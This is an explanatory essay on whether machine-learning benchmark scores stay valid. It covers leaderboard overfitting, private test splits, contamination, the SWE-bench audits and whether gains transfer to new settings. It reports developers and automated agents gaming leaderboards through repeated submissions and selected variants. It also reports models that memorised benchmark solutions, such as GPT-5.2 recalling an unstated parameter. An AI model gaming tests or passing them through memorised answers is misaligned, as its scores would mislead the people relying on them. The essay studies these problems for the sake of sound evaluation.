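A test has 10,000 yes/no questions with secret answers. Someone who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 answer sheets filled in by coin flips. The scores cluster around 50%, with a standard deviation of half a point. Whenever a sheet scores below 50%, the participant reverses every answer on it, so a score of 49.6% becomes 50.4%. The 1,000 sheets now average about 50.4%. The participant then submits a sheet that gives the majority answer to each question. On a typical question, about 504 of the 1,000 sheets are right, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the majority is right about 60%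 of the time. The leaderboard shows this 60% score, although the same method would score 50% on new questions.

Blum and Hardt's version discards the losing sheets instead of reversing them, which would give about 57% here. In their experiment, the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 labels, and the final submission scored well on those but no better than chance on the other 8,000. Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, rounded its scores to five decimal places, which is far too fine to stop the attack.

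The guarantee fails because the final sheet was not on any list drawn up in advance. The participant used each score to decide whether to reverse a sheet, so 1,000 scores could have led to any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ final sheets. For the formula to cover them all, k must be 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which permits an error of almost 19 points. In general, if k is the number of scores used this way, the possible error grows with √(k/n) instead of √(ln k/n). With 10,000 coin-flip sheets, the majority vote would reach 79%.

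Honest researchers can do a weaker version of this without noticing. A team gains information about the test's answers when it keeps every small change that raises the test score, or when it combines several models using weights that did well on the test.

### Two ways to ration feedback

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives participants less information about the test set. The leaderboard shows a new score only if a submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. If the margin is one percentage point, a participant can see at most about 100 improvements between 0% and 100%, however many models they submit. The possible error then grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. For a well-chosen margin, it is of the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples.

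A practical version sets the margin from the data. It compares the new submission with the previous best question by question and requires a gain larger than chance would usually produce. For the coin-flip sheets, the margin would be about 0.7 points. The luckiest of 1,000 sheets scores only about 51.6%, so the participant would see a few new scores and have almost nothing to combine.

The tradeoff is that the Ladder guarantees an accurate score only for the best model so far. A participant whose model is slightly worse learns only that it was not a clear improvement. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder can itself cause severe overfitting when the test is small. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant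 holds, so ten accounts require a test about ten times as large.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes the reusable holdout, which protects a wider range of questions about the data. The analyst can access the held-out split only through an algorithm that compares a model's scores on the training and held-out data. If the scores are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst gets the held-out score with random noise added. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for limiting how much any single record can affect a published result, so the answers can't reveal much about any one test question. The number of queries the method can answer grows exponentially with the size of the test, as long as the analyst's models do not overfit too often.

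Both methods require the test's owner to control access to the answers. They could not have protected CIFAR-10 or the ImageNet validation set, because anyone could download the labels. The reusable holdout also needs training data of the same kind as the test data. A language model trained on web pages usually has no training score that corresponds to its score on an exam.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

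In theory, then, repeated use should have made CIFAR-10 scores very unreliable. The test split has 10,000 images, and researchers saw exact scores when they used it for thousands of papers. On a yes/no test of that size, someone starting with random guesses could use the scores from 15,000 submissions to reach 84% accuracy.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, looked for wear from repeated use by building new test sets and running old models on them. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the same collection as the originals, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the original set. For ImageNet, they gathered 10,000 images uploaded to Flickr in the same period as the originals and hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to check them, following the original instructions.

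This is the ImageNet replication that Koyejo cites. Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 83% to 72%. The order of the models hardly changed, though, and the best CIFAR-10 model stayed first. On ImageNet, the top model fell to third and the fourth rose to first, but their original scores were less than half a point apart, and both scored 72.2% on the new images.

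Accuracy can fall on a new test because models were adapted to the old one, because the new images are harder, or because of bad luck in sampling. Luck accounts for about one point at most. To separate the other two, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. Researchers had more time to adapt newer models to the old test, so adaptation should have made their accuracy fall further, but it fell less. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues concluded that harder images were the likely cause.

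This argument depends partly on the scale. The best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and a much weaker model's fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The best model lost far less in percentage points but more in log-odds (1.06 against 0.78). On the probit scale, which uses the normal distribution and which Recht and colleagues found to fit their ImageNet results better, both models lost 0.45. An equal loss could come from harder images or from a form of adaptation that inflates every model's score by the same amount, which Recht and colleagues say they cannot rule out. The preserved order of the models is stronger evidence because it is the same on any of these scales.

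Recht and colleagues also showed how easily small choices can change the scores. From the same pool of Flickr images, they made three versions of the new ImageNet test, all correctly labelled, that differed in how many workers had agreed that an image belonged to its category. Average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test for the version with the most agreement and 12 points lower for the version with the least. This makes a gap of 11 to 14 points less alarming but doesn't fully explain it. The version with the largest fall best matched the original images in worker agreement, so something else about the new images must have made them harder.

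MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, allows a cleaner check. Its original test set had 60,000 digits, but only 10,000 became the standard test. Researchers later identified the other 50,000, as *Fairness and Machine Learning* recounts. These came from the same collection, so a difference in difficulty is much less of a worry. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) reports that the researchers who recovered the digits saw no overfitting on them, even though MNIST was by then two decades old.

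### Kaggle's public and private scores

Kaggle competitions provide the same kind of check on a much larger scale. The organisers divide the test data in two. Participants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and the private part decides the final ranking. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the rankings from the two parts in over one hundred competitions, with many kinds of data and model, and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting". *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) likewise found that public and private scores generally move in parallel, though some competitions had large gaps between them.

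This evidence is broader than the image replications, but Kaggle's rules make overfitting less likely. Kaggle limits how often people can submit and bases the prize on the private score, so a participant who games the public score gains nothing and may lose money. The developer of a commercial model, however, can benefit directly from a high public score.

Participants who chase the public score can make it less reliable. In a 2014 competition to detect signs of the Higgs boson, which drew almost 2,000 participants, the team that led the public ranking finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team said it was "playing" the leaderboard by adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise the public score. The team's public results show a sharp peak that is missing from its private results.

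There is less evidence for language tasks. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a check on a search engine benchmark in which the top system on 5,793 public queries ranked about third or fourth on 45 private ones. With so few private queries, chance could easily account for the drop.

### Why the damage was mild

The coin-flip attack is a worst case, and ordinary researchers don't work that way. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers behave more like the Ladder. If people mostly use a test to check whether a new model clearly beats the old record, and ignore everything else, they extract little information from it. The Higgs team used the scores much more aggressively and was misled by them, as this explanation would predict, but that is only one case.

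Mania and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that competing models are alike. They compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs and counted how often both were right or both were wrong on the same image. This happened on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if the models had made their mistakes independently.

Similarity between models helps because their scores can differ only through the questions on which the models differ. On a test of 10,000 questions, two equally good models that agree on 62% differ on 3,800, and chance typically separates their scores by about 0.6 points. If they agree on 85%, the gap is about 0.4 points. For models from an automated search on CIFAR-10, which agreed on 97.5% of images, it is under 0.2 points. A developer who picks the luckiest of many near-copies therefore gains very little. Similarity also helps explain why rankings are more reliable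 than scores, since an unusually hard question tends to lower all the models' scores together.

The paper's calculations show that similarity can't be the whole explanation. With 50,000 test images and models fixed in advance, the standard formula (computed more exactly than above) allows about 257,000 models before the risk of an error over one point reaches 5%. Taking similarity into account raises this to about a million. The stronger assumption that all models get the same easy images right and make independent mistakes on the rest raises it to about 100 million. But 100 million is only about 2²⁷, so someone who learned one yes-or-no fact from each score would reach that limit after 27 submissions. Mania and colleagues expect the full explanation to combine several causes, including the number of possible answers to each question, which makes a test's contents harder to guess.

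The size of the gains also explains part of the result. ImageNet accuracy rose 26 points, from 57% for AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom, to 83% for the best model that Recht and colleagues tested. Choosing the luckiest of a million fixed models on 50,000 images could inflate measured accuracy by at most about 1.3 points, far less than that gain.

Language models have less of this protection, partly because many of their tests are small. On a yes/no test with 448 questions, a majority vote of 1,000 coin-flip answer sheets that each scored above 50% would score about 88%. Developers can also automate the search, and an AI agent with unlimited submissions would try far more variants than a person. All these results assume that no model trained on the test questions, so they don't measure the effect of contamination.

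### Selection on a live leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is the best-known leaderboard with new questions every day, a design that might seem immune to reuse. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which each model has a strength π and model i beats model j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). This allows two models that were never paired to be compared through their results against shared opponents.

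Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models. They found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only one. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4 in 2025, and Google tested 10 between January and March of that year. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena.

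Even identical models get different scores, because each faces a different set of voters and prompts. The researchers entered two copies of one Cohere model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models scored between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, so a 17-point gap is ordinary. If those are 95% margins, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would on average score about 21 points too high. This is the regressional failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, and new questions don't prevent it.

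The size of the effect is disputed. The paper's summary of its simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical rebuttal, argues that the result depends entirely on how much variation the simulation assumed, and reports negligible differences after simulating 50 identical submissions. The two simulations are only partly comparable. Singh and colleagues assumed that the versions differ in quality, so part of their gain comes from finding a better version, whereas the scores of identical submissions differ only by luck.

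The part of a score that is due to luck shrinks as people vote on the published model. If a score starts 20 points too high after 2,000 votes, and the site pools old and new votes, the excess falls to about 10 points after 2,000 more votes and to 5 after 6,000 more. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* makes this argument and adds that every company may test several versions. But it also acknowledges that LMArena used to publish a score once a model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of private testing. A model's first public score, the one most likely to make the news, could therefore rest entirely on the votes that had led its developer to choose it.

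The operators promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, they would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. The 10-version limit is generous, because picking the best of 10 identical copies raises the score by chance about three quarters as much as picking the best of 27.

Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059 when Singh and colleagues entered them in the Arena, with nine models in between. Some of that gap may be luck, but if Arena voters do prefer one version, a developer who picks it will keep the advantage as new votes come in. The higher score then accurately measures what Arena voters like. Whether it also indicates a better model depends on how well their taste represents everyone else's.

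Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different shares of Arena data. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a Llama model on a set of Arena prompts, while the copy trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a separate multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, were nearly the same, at 66.5% and 65.9%. But MMLU doesn't measure how helpful a model is in conversation, and another model, not people, judged the comparisons. The experiment therefore shows that Arena data doesn't improve knowledge, but leaves open whether users elsewhere would have preferred the new answers.

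About 7% of the Arena prompts in a sample from December 2024 also came up again word for word the next month, which favours companies that receive more of the data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it. The mix of prompts also changes. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to almost 16% in December 2024. A model that left the Arena before such a shift keeps a score from an easier or harder mix, and by the paper's count the site had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models. In a simulation with four models, withdrawing one halfway through a change of tasks changed the order of the other three.

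In an extreme case of selection, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 in the Arena that it had not released to the public. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes the operators' statement that this entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Arena then added the released version separately. By September 2025, LMArena's policy was to list only generally available models. Users can now be sure of getting the model that earned the score, but its developer may still have chosen it from many private versions. Willison objects that the scores of the rejected versions stay secret, although they would help outsiders judge how good a company's models usually are.

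## Do secret or newly written questions keep a benchmark valid?

The reassuring results on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Kaggle don't address contamination, meaning test questions or answers in a model's training data. Image researchers could check for it because they knew which photographs were in the training split. Language models train on text from the web, where people post benchmark questions, answers and discussions of both. Unless a developer publishes its training data, outsiders can't show that a test was absent from it.

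Developers often try to prevent contamination by deleting training documents that share long runs of words with a benchmark, but a rephrased question gets past this filter. A document can also give away an answer without containing the question. For example, if a test asks whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023, a news report from 2024 can reveal the answer.

The damage from a leaked benchmark depends on how often the model has seen its questions. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, re-analysed the Hubble experiment, in which researchers trained two otherwise identical models and inserted benchmark documents into the training data of only one. A single copy of a document raised accuracy on its questions by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. Sixteen copies raised it by about 21 points, and 256 copies by 40. A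 stray copy of a test may therefore do little harm, but a popular benchmark copied across thousands of websites could be badly compromised.

Benchmark designers have three main defences. They can keep the questions secret, write new questions that match the old ones, or use only questions created after a model's training data ended.

### Private splits

The owner of a private split publishes a few sample questions, keeps the rest secret, runs each model on the secret questions and publishes only the scores. This is simple if the model's parameters are public, because the owner can run the model on its own computers. A commercial model usually runs on its developer's servers, so the owner has to send the questions to the company whose model it is testing.

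ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks, divides its questions into sets with three levels of secrecy. Anyone can download the public set and train on it. The organisers use the semi-private set to score commercial models, so the companies could in principle record those questions. They reserve the private set for a Kaggle contest in which entries run without internet access. The private set is the safest, but the organisers can't use it to test leading commercial models unless the developers hand over the parameters.

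The secrecy of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath depends on an agreement with a company whose models it tests. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the original 300 problems. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except that it would receive only the statements of 50 problems in a planned holdout set. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement, and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which set a record on the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

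Nothing in these accounts shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* quotes a statement from Epoch that mentions a verbal agreement not to do so. Outsiders can't check whether a company keeps such an agreement. Even without training on the problems, a company that can read them could use them to choose between versions of a model, or pay people to write similar practice problems.

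The holdout gives outsiders some evidence. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that by the time Epoch tested GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the main set (Tiers 1–3) and the solutions to 237 of them. In the hardest set, Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions and had not seen the other 20. The earlier result for GPT-5.2 Pro comes from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

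| Model and problem set | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where Epoch held them out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

If OpenAI's access had inflated the scores, its models should have done worse on the held-out problems. On Tier 4 they did better. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 points worse, but there were only 53 held-out problems, so the margin of error is about plus or minus 15 points and the gap is compatible with either no inflation or quite a lot.

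The comparison also assumes that the two parts are equally hard. If the 20 held-out problems in Tier 4 are easier, that could hide an advantage on the other 28. Scores from other companies' models would help test this, because those companies had access to neither part. If their models also did much better on the held-out problems, those problems are probably easier.

### Matched questions and GSM1k

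Researchers can't make a public benchmark secret again, but they can write a second version and see whether scores fall. Recht and colleagues did this for ImageNet but could not fully explain why the new images were harder. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid that problem when they made a new version of GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems.

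For GSM1k, a new version of GSM8k, human writers saw three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones that needed a similar number of steps, without help from language models. Reviewers checked the problems, and other people then solved each one without seeing the intended answer. The researchers discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the quality checks. The researchers then removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k, because large numbers are harder for models. This left 1,205 problems.

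Several checks suggested that GSM1k matched GSM8k well. People shown four GSM8k problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In a 15-minute test, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8k problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems, so the new set was if anything slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data is older than GSM8k, did about equally well on both sets.

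The researchers tested models between April and July 2024. Scores fell by up to 8 percentage points on the new GSM1k problems. Almost every size and version in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern, but more weakly. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did better on GSM1k.

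If a model scores around 80%, its two scores can differ by about 3 points by chance alone, given the size of the tests. A 2-point drop in one model could therefore be due to chance. A drop across a whole model family is better evidence, though models in one family often share training data and so aren't fully independent.

Even the models whose scores dropped had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which had more than 25 times as many parameters. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because a strong enough model can solve new problems even if it has seen the old ones, since they doubt that the company protected only its largest model from contamination. If so, a steady score shows that a model can do the arithmetic, but not that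 its training data was clean.

The researchers also looked for signs of memorisation by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8k test. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, even though it assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models dropped very little despite assigning it a high probability, and Llemma's published training data contained a few GSM8k problems.

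So contamination was probably only part of the explanation. Developers might also have trained on similar problems, or used GSM8k scores to decide which version of a model to release. Neither practice would put test questions into the training data, so a word-matching filter would not detect them.

A matched set is expensive and stays useful for only a limited time. To test commercial models, the researchers had to send them the GSM1k problems. They thought companies were unlikely to train on these, but withheld a few problems as a precaution. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, or sooner if three independently developed open models reached 95%.

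### Questions newer than the training data

A benchmark can use new questions and record when each first appeared, instead of keeping its questions secret. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) takes problems from programming contests on the websites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and labels each with the date of its contest. To test a model, a researcher counts only problems from contests held after the model's training data ends (the cut-off), or after its release date if the developer hasn't published a cut-off.

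The dates can also help detect contamination. A DeepSeek model did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, just before the model was released, than on earlier ones. GPT-4o's results fell for problems published from about autumn 2023, when its training data ended. Jain and colleagues concluded that both models had probably trained on the older problems.

A drop in scores at the cut-off doesn't prove contamination. The contests might have become harder, or the model might know less about later topics. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on forecasting questions, such as whether some event will happen by a given date. They used only questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after the models' cut-offs, so no model could have read the answers. Four of the five models still did significantly better on the older half of the questions than on the newer half,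 because their knowledge had gone out of date. People usually take this pattern as a sign of contamination.

More questions of the same kind would not solve this problem. Zhang and Stadie write the measured error as

m = m₀ − L

where m₀ is the error the model would make with legitimate knowledge only, and L is the reduction due to leaked answers. Suppose a model's average error is 0.15 on questions from before its cut-off and 0.20 on later ones. If its honest error on the old questions would also have been 0.20, leakage accounts for 0.05. If it would have been 0.15, there was no leakage. And if the old questions were harder, so that the honest error would have been 0.25, leakage accounts for 0.10. Testing more questions gives a more precise value of m, but it can't separate m₀ from L. For the same reason, equal scores before and after the cut-off don't prove that a test is clean.

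Researchers can use a control model to estimate how much of a fall in accuracy comes from leakage. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 70% to 60% at its cut-off, while a model that could not have seen any of the answers falls from 55% to 50% over the same period. If legitimate knowledge fades equally fast in both, 5 points of the first model's fall come from fading knowledge or harder questions, and the other 5 from leakage. Its corrected score on the old questions is therefore 65%. A weak control makes this method overestimate leakage, because a model that knows little about any period has little recent knowledge to lose.

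Zhang and Stadie applied a version of this method to LiveCodeBench. Their control models had cut-offs in 2025, after the dates being tested, so any exposure the controls had should not have changed at those dates. Compared with the controls, GPT-4o lost 9 points at its October 2023 cut-off, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 9.5 points at its April 2024 cut-off. Neither showed a reliable drop at the other dates tested. This is much stronger evidence than the original drops, because harder contests would have affected every model at the same time.

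Zhang and Stadie applied the same approach to forecasting questions and found signs of leakage in GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cut-off, though only 60 questions fell before that date. They found no significant leakage in five other models whose raw scores had looked suspicious, but they don't claim those models are free of it, because the tests could have missed small effects.

Dated questions also stop being new to later models. The LiveCodeBench release used in *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, has 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. GPT-5.4's cut-off is August 2025, so every problem in that release is old enough to be in its training data. Even an up-to-date release would have few new problems. At that release's average of about 44 problems a month, a model tested three months after its cut-off would face about 130 new ones, and its score would have a margin of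 error of up to 8 or 9 points.

### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. The model receives a bug report or change request from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before the fix. It then edits the code. The benchmark runs tests that the model can't see, including tests from the original fix and others that check that nothing else has broken. The model passes only if its code passes them all.

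The first version of SWE-bench, from 2023, had vague instructions and unreasonable tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its tasks, three to each task, and released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon quoted scores on it in most major model launches. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised everyone to stop using it.

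After the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

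The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one task, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the instructions never mentioned. A model that fixed the bug but gave its function another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the model hadn't been asked to do. One task described a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

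These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that its model found hard. But the 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. The record of 80.9% was already close to that, which could explain much of the apparent slowdown.

OpenAI also found signs that models had memorised solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the instructions did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that the real project had added this parameter around version 4.1.

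To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the official fix, so a second model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reproduced the essential lines of one fix. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task and its fix when given little more than the task's ID.

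This is convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks. It doesn't show how much their scores benefited, because OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model could recall or what the scores would have been without those tasks. OpenAI's claim that gains on the benchmark "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real software work therefore goes further than the published evidence.

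OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder cases of memorisation. According to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), OpenAI withdrew that recommendation five months later, in July 2026, after the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second audit. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined these tasks, ran their tests and studied the models' attempts. A researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task separately and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

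### Errors that raise scores and errors that lower them

The audits found some errors that lower scores and others that raise them. Some tests require a function name that the task doesn't mention, so correct solutions fail and scores drop. Scores rise when tests check too little and incomplete solutions pass, or when models have memorised the answers.

SWE-bench Pro must have had a mixture of broken tasks, including some that models could pass. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would have been about 70%, but the best model scored 80.3%. Tests that checked too little explain part of the difference. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Even if the best model passed all of these and every sound task, it would have reached only about 75% on the engineers' count or 77% on the agents' count. So it must have passed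 some tasks with other flaws, perhaps by guessing the missing requirement, inferring it from the surrounding code or remembering the original fix.

Memorised answers can distort rankings when a benchmark's tests are unfair, because a model that has memorised the original fix can pass tests that an honest solution would fail. Suppose 82 of 500 tasks are impossible without inside knowledge. Model A solves 85% of the other 418 and none of the 82, so it scores 71%. Model B solves 80% of the 418 but has memorised the answers to 31 of the 82, so it scores 73% and ranks above Model A despite being worse at programming.

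Some errors are easy to find. *USA* reports that the official solutions to 12 of 70 problems from NaturalCodeBench, another coding test, failed the benchmark's own tests. Running the official solutions catches tests that reject them, but misses tests that accept only the official solution. OpenAI needed several rounds of expert review to find tests of that second kind.

Secrecy makes errors harder to find because fewer people can look for them. All but 12 of FrontierMath's problems are private. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* announced a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed. Earlier comparisons of scores on the benchmark had therefore relied on many flawed problems.

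### Do private tests saturate more slowly?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks to find out which kinds become saturated. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer separate the top models reliably and those models are close to the highest score that the benchmark seems to allow. Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, on a test of n questions:

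SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

index = exp( −[(s₁ − s₅) / SE]² )

SE is the uncertainty in the gap between the two scores. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with SE, and close to 0 when it is large. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7.

That count depends heavily on the formula. The usual statistical formula divides by n, but the researchers divided by its square root so that a few enormous tests would not dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 81% on a 500-question test and the fifth best scores 77%. The published formula gives an index of 0.90, which is highly saturated, but dividing by n gives 0.09, which is barely saturated. Akhtar and colleagues checked this choice on their data and found that the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only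 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation categories. The study is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

The researchers found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that designers should not rely on private test data alone. The advice is sensible, but the comparison is very weak evidence for it because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the true saturation rate among private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. With so few, the researchers could easily have missed a large protective effect.

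Saturation also differs from contamination. As Akhtar and colleagues point out, a test can saturate because models have mastered the task, which is as possible on a secret test as on a public one. A contaminated test may also look unsaturated if some models have memorised more of it than others. Even a much larger study of saturation therefore could not show whether secrecy prevents contamination from inflating scores.

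In the paper, older benchmarks were also more often saturated (55% of those over five years old, against 43% of those under two), but the trend was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, but this follows partly from the formula, because a larger n reduces SE and so lowers the index for any given gap.

### What a private split protects against

A model can't score well on a private split by repeating answers from its training data, as long as the split stays private. This is valuable because the Hubble results suggest that memorisation can add tens of points. But Blum and Hardt's coin-flipping participant reached a high score without seeing any answers, using only the leaderboard's feedback. A private split is just as vulnerable to this method if its owner publishes precise scores for every attempt. Secrecy also doesn't stop a developer from practising on the same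 kind of question, particularly if the public samples reveal the format.

Who controls a secret benchmark also matters. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5 included a score of 73.1% on a benchmark called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for the previous model. OpenAI did not disclose what was in the test or how anyone had checked it. The questions may never have appeared on the web, but OpenAI both controls the test and gains from a high score. Outsiders can't inspect it for flaws, as they could with SWE-bench Verified.

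Ganhotra argues that every published score, including those on companies' internal benchmarks, should come with a record of how people checked the benchmark, what they removed and how they tested for leaks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models, recommends funding evaluators outside the leading AI companies to maintain tightly controlled private tests and develop tests with new questions every month. The two kinds of test work best together. An evaluator who adds new questions each month can also run older models on them. If the older models' scores also fall, the new questions are probably harder, but if only the newest model's score falls, its earlier result is suspect.

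## When does a gain carry over to other data, tasks and harnesses?

Private splits and newly written questions test whether a model can answer more questions of the same kind. People who read benchmark results usually want to know something broader, such as whether the best classifier of web photographs is also the best at classifying eye scans, or whether a coding agent would still lead with different tools. A gain transfers if it also appears in the new setting.

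### Scores, rankings and improvements

A score transfers from one setting to another if a model gets about the same result in both. A ranking transfers if the models finish in the same order. An improvement transfers if the gap between two models is about the same size in both settings. The invented scores below are for four models, from oldest to newest, on a benchmark and in three other settings.

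| Model | Benchmark | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| 2 | 70 | 40 | 58 | 58 |
| 3 | 80 | 50 | 59 | 52 |
| 4 | 90 | 60 | 60 | 40 |

In setting A, every model loses 30 points, but the order of the models and the 10-point gaps between them stay the same. In setting B, the order also stays the same, so the rank correlation with the benchmark is 1, but the last two gains shrink from 10 points to 1. Someone could still use the benchmark to choose a model, but it would greatly overstate the speed of progress. In setting C, the model that scored best on the benchmark is the worst of the four. Researchers have found real cases that resemble each setting.

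### A straight line between two tests

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found many cases like setting A. They trained image classifiers on one dataset, then tested each on held-out images from that dataset and on images from a different source. They plotted each classifier's accuracy on one test against its accuracy on the other, with both axes on the probit scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The study covered more than 3,000 trained models, from deep networks to much older methods.

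The points often lay very close to a straight line. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models on the new test set that Recht and colleagues built, and 0.984 for 162 models tested on satellite images from later years than their training data. Accuracy usually fell on the new images, but by a predictable amount. Making a network larger, training it for longer or giving it more data of the same kind moved it along the same line.

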